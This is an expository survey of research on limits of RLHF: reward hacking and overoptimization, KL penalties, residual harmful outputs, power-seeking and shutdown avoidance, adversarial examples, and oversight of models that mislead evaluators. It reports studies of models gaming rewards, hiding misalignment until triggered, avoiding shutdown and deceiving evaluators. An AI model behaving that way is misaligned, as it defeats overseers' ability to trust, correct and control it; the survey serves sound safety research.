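The theorem rules out a guarantee against reward hacking, but it does not show that hacking will occur. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of just two policies, even if the difference is tiny and training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition may be too strict, and that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change that its reward undervalues. A neural network can also produce only a small subset of all conceivable policies, and the theorem need not hold on such a subset. As evidence that hacking does occur, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

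### Goals that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger claim about a narrower case. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot pursues a fixed goal that includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that its goal mentions only revenue and engagement:

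| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce. It then keeps sacrificing diversity and well-being for more of both after the gains have stopped justifying the losses, and leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

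In this example the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute that the goal omits must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the first condition. The result holds for every optimisation algorithm and every fixed goal that leaves something out.

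The result depends mainly on two assumptions, that the goal is fixed and that it leaves out some attributes. A robot that could hold the unmentioned attributes constant would do no damage, though it is hard to stop a robot from affecting things nobody has listed. The designers can also change the goal as the system works, so that it always covers what they currently care about most. In the example, they would switch the system off once all four attributes reached 5. Updating the goal works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections. One way to do this within RLHF is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training.

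A learned reward model also differs from the proxy in the theorem because it usually reflects, at least slightly, everything that influenced the evaluators. It may therefore represent diversity or well-being poorly rather than omit them entirely. The theorem fits best where evaluators cannot see an attribute at all.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and 90% of these were used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against each proxy and checked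 the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and for best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

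The coefficient $\alpha$ gives the initial benefit of optimising, and $\beta$ gives the rate at which that benefit declines. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The peak is therefore at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it runs as follows:

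| Responses to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

On this curve, choosing from 60,000 responses instead of 1,400 loses only 7% of the gain, and losing all of it would take an impractical number of responses. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak out to $d = 5$ and doubles its height. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point, so it is more likely to pass its peak, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

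On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as the proxy selects from more responses. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which also had a good gold score. The best of 100 by proxy score was an answer about tornadoes, with a far higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a gold score below zero. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of the sponge answer.

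The gold score declined less with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same at every size while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

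Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but stop being better at lengths that only an optimised policy produces. Random noise cannot explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. The true reward then rises by less than the proxy score, but never falls.

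Overoptimisation also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The gold-model design leaves out two problems that could matter more. It measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want, so the curves do not show an evaluator's blind spots. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their policies to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

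### How much more data would buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They first proved a limit in a simple model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

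$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is about 8.7. Moving the policy further than that cannot raise the limit, because the data contain too little information to guide it.

They then trained proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well. Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted clearly worse, explaining at most about 80% and 57% of the variation, respectively.

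More data therefore reduces the harm from an imperfect reward, but with steeply diminishing returns. The comparison also makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the gold model to find each peak. A developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising, and has to pay for new human judgements to learn when to stop.

### When a KL penalty fails

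Developers use a KL penalty partly to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they thought this might depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

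Suppose the chance that a response from the starting model has an error above $t$ in its score is $t^{-3}$. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. If the policy instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, the average score rises as much and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. The policy scores much higher while behaving almost exactly as before, so people get almost no benefit from training.

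If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, errors above 1,000 are so rare that producing them 1% of the time requires a divergence of about 10. In this light-tailed case, a policy needs a large divergence to get a high score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. An imperfect reward therefore need not lead to reward hacking, even under very strong optimisation.

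To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary chatbot responses looked approximately normal, and hence light-tailed, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would earn extreme scores. The best example scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the starting model was very unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02, at a divergence of 13 from the starting model.

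That result is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but such a search covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The result also doesn't explain why the gold scores decline. If errors are light-tailed, the independence assumption must be false. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the average error is zero at every level of true value, but large errors occur only among mediocre responses. Selecting for extreme scores then selects mediocre responses, and the gain disappears.

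Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure and does little harm when extreme scores are mostly mistakes. It does more harm in tasks such as trading shares, where real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. A cap would teach a trading agent to ignore the difference between a bad day's losses and ruin.

### Reducing reward hacking, or hiding it

The curves suggest several ways to reduce hacking within RLHF. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with fresh feedback before each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and a distance of 5, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.6. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that distances add up. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the policy move further only as the logarithm of the amount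 of data grows. Combining several reward models cannot correct a mistake they all share, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that it reduced hacking without eliminating it.

A 2025 study from Anthropic found that a model that learns to hack rewards in the company's production reinforcement learning can become misaligned in other ways, and that changing the training prompt reduced this misalignment. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the behaviour that developers don't want later. Hacking then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat unprompted.

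A low rate of misbehaviour after such a change may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Maxime Riché and a co-author argued in February 2026 that a similar effect confounds experiments on inoculation prompting, because a model can learn to tie the bad behaviour to the training prompt. To tell whether an intervention has removed misalignment or only hidden it, developers would have to test the model in settings that resemble its training as well as on ordinary requests.

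### Responses that never reach probability zero

Even with a perfect reward model, RLHF with a KL penalty could not entirely eliminate an unwanted response that the starting model could give. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for every finite reward, no response's probability falls to zero unless it started there. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* calls methods with this property support-preserving, where the support is the set of responses with a probability above zero.

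Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses are harmful, and they all score 5 points lower than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces their probability to about 1 in 15,000. A service that answers a billion such requests a day would still give 68,000 harmful responses daily. With $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is about 2 in $10^{24}$, and the same service would wait more than a trillion years for one. Both policies preserve the support, but only the first has a practical problem. (The second also relies ten times more heavily on the reward model being right.)

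*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a particular theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, someone can choose a prompt that brings it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. As a rough illustration, we can treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a weight of one in a million on the badly behaved writer. If each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come before the badly behaved writer's text as before the well-behaved writer's, six sentences make the odds even and nine make bad behaviour 99.9% likely.

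The conclusion depends on how accurately that picture describes real systems. Training may teach a model to respond safely to exactly the contexts that would otherwise favour bad behaviour, and real systems limit the length of prompts. A simpler way to get a rare bad response is to keep trying. Someone with unlimited attempts has an even chance of getting a 1-in-15,000 response within about 10,000 attempts.

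*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment* adds filters that check outputs but can query the model only a limited number of times. Its theorem on persistence nearly restates its assumption, since the total probability of harmful responses stays above zero if training multiplies each one's probability by something above zero. Its measurements are more informative. With one filter, raising the number of queries from 1 to 16 to 64 lowered the rate of harmful outputs from 42% to 28% to 26% for a small model, and from 24% to 12% to 9% for the largest one tested.

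The paper calls the remaining rate a harm floor, but a few measurements up to 64 queries cannot show where the decline stops. The paper used keyword rules to label outputs as harmful, so some of the remainder may be mislabelled. One of its own lower limits also shrinks in proportion to the number of queries, so it limits how far harm can fall with a given number of queries and does not set a fixed floor. A filter that is allowed to replace any doubtful output with a fixed refusal can reach zero harm, though it would refuse many harmless requests.

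Training methods other than RLHF also preserve support, because language models normally turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. Developers can remove unlikely outputs by refusing to sample them, without changing the training method. Safety therefore depends on the size of the remaining probability, especially under prompts chosen to increase it.

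### Optimal policies and power

Power-seeking is the last of the ten entries that Casper and colleagues label fundamental, and it also starts from a theorem about maximising rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in forever can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

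"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the other 99 states makes staying on optimal. So if all arrangements of the rewards are equally likely, an agent that cares only about where it ends up should avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

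The assumption about arrangements is the first weak point in applying this to RLHF, because developers do not arrange rewards at random and can reward a model for accepting shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also objects to the inference that agents will pursue power if it would help with many goals. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that AI systems will seek power to an extreme degree and at everyone else's expense. As evidence that models understand such limits, he reports that GPT-4o refused, in a hypothetical case, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent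 would act while pursuing a reward.

Trained models are not optimal policies either. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for future work, and a later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses it. In RLHF, the KL penalty widens the gap from optimal, because even perfect training would not reach the highest reward. Suppose the starting model takes some power-seeking action once in a million times, and the action raises the reward by 1. The best policy takes the action about 2.7 times in a million with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, and about 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The objection that trained models are far from optimal is therefore strong for lightly trained chatbots, but it weakens as developers optimise harder for rewards that power helps to earn.

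## A long record of failed fixes: adversarial examples

Training a policy against an imperfect reward model tends to expose that model's mistakes. Since 2013, researchers have searched more directly for mistakes in neural networks that classify images, using adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that the network gets wrong. Dozens of proposed defences have failed, and the best approach so far works only partly. Nobody has proved that the problem is unsolvable for real photographs, so the case for calling it fundamental rests largely on this record.

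### The standard test

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and ships. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change each number by up to 8. If $x$ is an image with its colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

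$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such change exists. Researchers can't check every possible change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that survive them all. This can only overestimate the true figure, because a better attack may break some of the surviving images. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. In a large study, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for almost every defense tested.

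Small changes can fool a network because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the image's 3,072 numbers by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. Random changes of 8/255 mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total moves by 1.9, about 55 times as far. An attacker can find such changes in a real network by using backpropagation, as in training, but adjusting the pixels instead of the weights to increase the error. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary network that labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

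### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows both the network and the defence, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

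Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to find changes that fool the network. Such changes still exist, and the attacker can find them by keeping the rounding when computing the network's answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Rounding barely alters an image, so this substitute gradient is accurate enough to guide the attack.

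Some defences altered each image at random, and Athalye and colleagues overcame them by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. Other defences put the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. They overcame these by rewriting the problem in different variables to avoid the long computation.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
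| Recoding colour values | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detecting altered images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Compressing or reassembling images | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Altering images at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replacing images with a generative model's output | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55% |
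| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training that reuses another network's attacks | CIFAR-10, with changes half as large | 15% |

Some of the papers combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone. The 55% is for the defence that was only partly broken. The principle behind that defence offers no protection, but the attack that should work best in theory did not work perfectly in practice.

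Adversarial training, in the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, does not hide anything. At each step of training it attacks the current network, then teaches the network the correct labels for the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures the error and $\delta$ stays within the allowed limits. Athalye and colleagues could still fool the resulting network on about half of the images, but that was consistent with what its developers had claimed.

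### What fifty failures are evidence of

By 2025, attackers had bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). These defences were far from independent attempts. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 shared the same flaw, hiding gradients, so their failure counts heavily against that approach and only slightly against other ideas. If the attempts had been independent, with an unknown chance of success, a standard rule of induction would give the next defence about a 2% chance of working.

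The repeated failures are also evidence of weak testing. A single successful attack refutes a defence, so its developers have to show that no attack succeeds, including attacks designed specifically against it. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. For example, random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or allowing larger changes to the input may not make the attack more successful. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't prove this, because the signs don't cover every case.

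Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation, since in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. These models are all variations on one idea, however, so they are better evidence about the limits of adversarial training than about the limits of robust classification in general.

### Geometry in many dimensions

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) distinguishes four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet. Researchers have proved results supporting each of the first three, but only for particular kinds of data.

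The argument that no robust classifier exists comes from geometry. On an ordinary globe, 90% of the southern hemisphere lies more than a tenth of the globe's radius from the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, almost none of it does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use this fact to limit every possible classifier of points on such a sphere. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The share of its points that the classifier labels correctly, and that a move of length $\varepsilon$ cannot push into another class, is at most

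$$V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $V$ is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. If the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, $V$ is 2. With $n = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most one point in 3.7 million is then safe.

This result depends on classes being spread out. If $V$ is more than about 7 million, the formula allows every point to be safe. Real photographs are highly concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and most combinations of colour values look like noise. The theorem also has little bearing on the standard test, which limits changes to 8/255. Images with colour values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere, and for a cube the main formula doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist within that limit, even if the images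 are spread evenly.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that having many dimensions is not enough to make images vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it also doubles both the length of the image and the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier. In their experiments, photographs with 3,072 dimensions were much more vulnerable than enlarged digits with 3,136. They attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, and suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than people expect. Yet they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change.

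In 2018 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by assuming that a smooth function generates images from random numbers. A small change to those numbers is enough to move the image into another class, and because the function is smooth, the image changes only a little. Bubeck and colleagues object that people recognise images robustly and with few errors, so the function behind real photographs is probably not smooth enough for the result to matter.

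### A conflict with accuracy

A robust classifier might exist but have to be less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove such a tradeoff for a simple task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 95%, and each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

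Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of this average to $-0.03y$, so that its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

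No classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this task. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label and the strong feature usually points to the right one. But the two also disagree in 5% of unaltered cases, where a classifier should follow the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. It cannot tell them apart from attacked cases, so the same limit applies there. Since the strong feature is right 95% of the time, robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with an error rate of $e$ has robust accuracy of at most $19e$. One that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

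The proof assumes that no feature, or combination of features, is both robust and almost perfectly accurate. If the strong feature always equalled the label, the conflict between robustness and accuracy would disappear. In real networks, Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. This gap fits the toy model, but it would also appear if adversarial training were merely an inefficient way to learn.

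In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues gave a reason to prefer the second explanation. They found that images from different classes in standard datasets are separated by much more than the changes allowed in the test, so a classifier could in principle be both robust and accurate on them. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, note that with wide enough separation, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are the same. They also prove that demanding slightly too much robustness can make the two disagree on half of all cases. However, separation between known images does not show how to label new ones, so a robust and accurate classifier may exist even if no one can train it.

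### Too little data or too much computation

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes of data, each a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. According to Bubeck and colleagues, this work showed that one example can be enough to learn an ordinary classifier, while the number needed to learn a robust one grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. For 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. A requirement of that size would be demanding but would not rule out robustness. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify it, although the search may take exponential time.

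That leaves computation as a possible obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that is easy to learn without robustness, and for which a modest amount of data determines a robust classifier. They prove that no efficient algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data can find one. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, learn this way. Because the proof restricts the algorithm, it doesn't rely on an unproved hypothesis, unlike the hardness results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

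Algorithms outside the restriction can sometimes do much better, as solving linear equations does for parity. Bubeck and colleagues know of no similar shortcut for their task and would consider one a remarkable breakthrough. The more serious gap is between their task and classifying photographs. They designed the data to be hard by hiding the difference between the classes in a few random directions, and the proof does not imply that photographs of cats and dogs differ this way.

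### Causes inside the network

More recent explanations concern what networks learn. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that a network confidently assigned to a class such as "cat" and measured how many dimensions these images filled. For an ordinary network, they filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class fill only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Most of the images the network classifies as cats look like noise to people. Because these images fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog or a ship is close to one of them.

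If this explanation is right, networks whose classes fill fewer dimensions should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 networks, though a correlation does not show which is the cause. Even in the most robust networks, classes filled far more dimensions than real photographs do.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have units. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change many of them slightly to produce a large error in another. In small artificial networks, more overlap caused more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on overlap, which they measured indirectly. They note that researchers still disagree about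 the basic mechanism.

Under both explanations, the problem lies in the networks that training currently produces, not in the images. A better algorithm is therefore conceivable, but neither paper presents one that solves the problem.

### Whether scale removes the failure

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how fast the failure shrinks with more data and computation. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the formula

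$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is a measure of error, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, some of which depend on the quality of the artificial images. The last two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they become.

The researchers used the formula to choose a more efficient balance between network size and data, and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous record. A larger network trained on more data beat a smaller one on both robust accuracy (73.71% against 71.59%) and ordinary accuracy (93.68% against 93.11%), so these networks had not yet reached a point where one kind of accuracy must fall for the other to rise.

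The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any network trained in the study and cover only one training method and one type of network. They are still good evidence that scaling up adversarial training alone will not solve the problem at an affordable price.

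Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 altered images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some had become unrecognisable, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, so most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

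If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match may be partly luck, since it compares a distant extrapolation with the answers of three colleagues. The attacks also targeted the network, not people, so the figure does not measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. But the invalid images show that part of the ceiling comes from the test, because a classifier could get a perfect score only by answering "horse" for some images in which people see a different animal.

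This also limits what separation between classes can show. Real photographs of a horse and a deer may differ by far more than 8 in many colour values, but an attack can make the horse unrecognisable with smaller changes, because the altered image need not resemble any particular photograph of a deer.

Most of the failures were real, however. Without the invalid images, the network's score rose only to 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for people. It still misclassified 1,902 images that people could usually read.

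### The record in 2026

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built it in *MeanSparse* (2024) by adding a step to a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. The step replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit.

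This last gain of 1.57 points is somewhat uncertain because the gradient is zero within the blocked range, as it was in many of the defences that failed in 2018. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, which offers some protection against a false result. Amini and colleagues also tried an attack designed for their method, but on a small network. The earlier figure of 73.71% is therefore the safer estimate of what adversarial training has achieved.

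The lack of a newer record doesn't prove that progress has stopped, since much of the field has moved on to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that even robustness to small, bounded changes remains "largely unsolved". They add that such robustness was always necessary for security but never sufficient, because a real attacker need not stay within those bounds. Newer defences for language models have also tended to fail under determined testing.

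Researchers have not settled whether robust image classification is possible. Every impossibility proof relies on an assumption that photographs may not satisfy, and robust accuracy has risen from 47% to about 75% since 2018. But adversarial training still fails on many images that people can recognize, and scaling it up is prohibitively expensive. The claimed limit now concerns a particular training method and the cost of improving it, and the target is now human performance on valid images instead of a perfect score. That cost is the main reason to doubt Casper and colleagues' classification of adversarial weakness as "tractable".

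## Experiments on supervising models that exceed their supervisors

Researchers can count a classifier's mistakes on altered photographs because people can usually see what each photograph shows, but RLHF is harder to check when people can't tell whether a response is right. Casper and colleagues claim that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that models can learn to mislead them. They label both limitations fundamental. To test such claims, researchers use tasks where they know the right answer and the evaluators don't. They use similar tasks to test methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

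People can sometimes easily supervise a model that outperforms them. For example, a proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof that most people could not find. Supervision becomes difficult when the work is hard both to do and to check.

### Flaws that evaluators miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of some aspect of a text. A language model had written some of the summaries, people had written others as well as they could, and people had written the rest to include a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The evaluators had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, but they found only 27% of the planted flaws.

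Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people miss over half of the critical errors in summaries written by models. But the 27% figure comes from human-written summaries with planted flaws, and there was no similar list of known flaws for the model-written ones. The study therefore better supports the claim that careful readers overlook deliberate deception than the claim that they overlook a model's ordinary mistakes.

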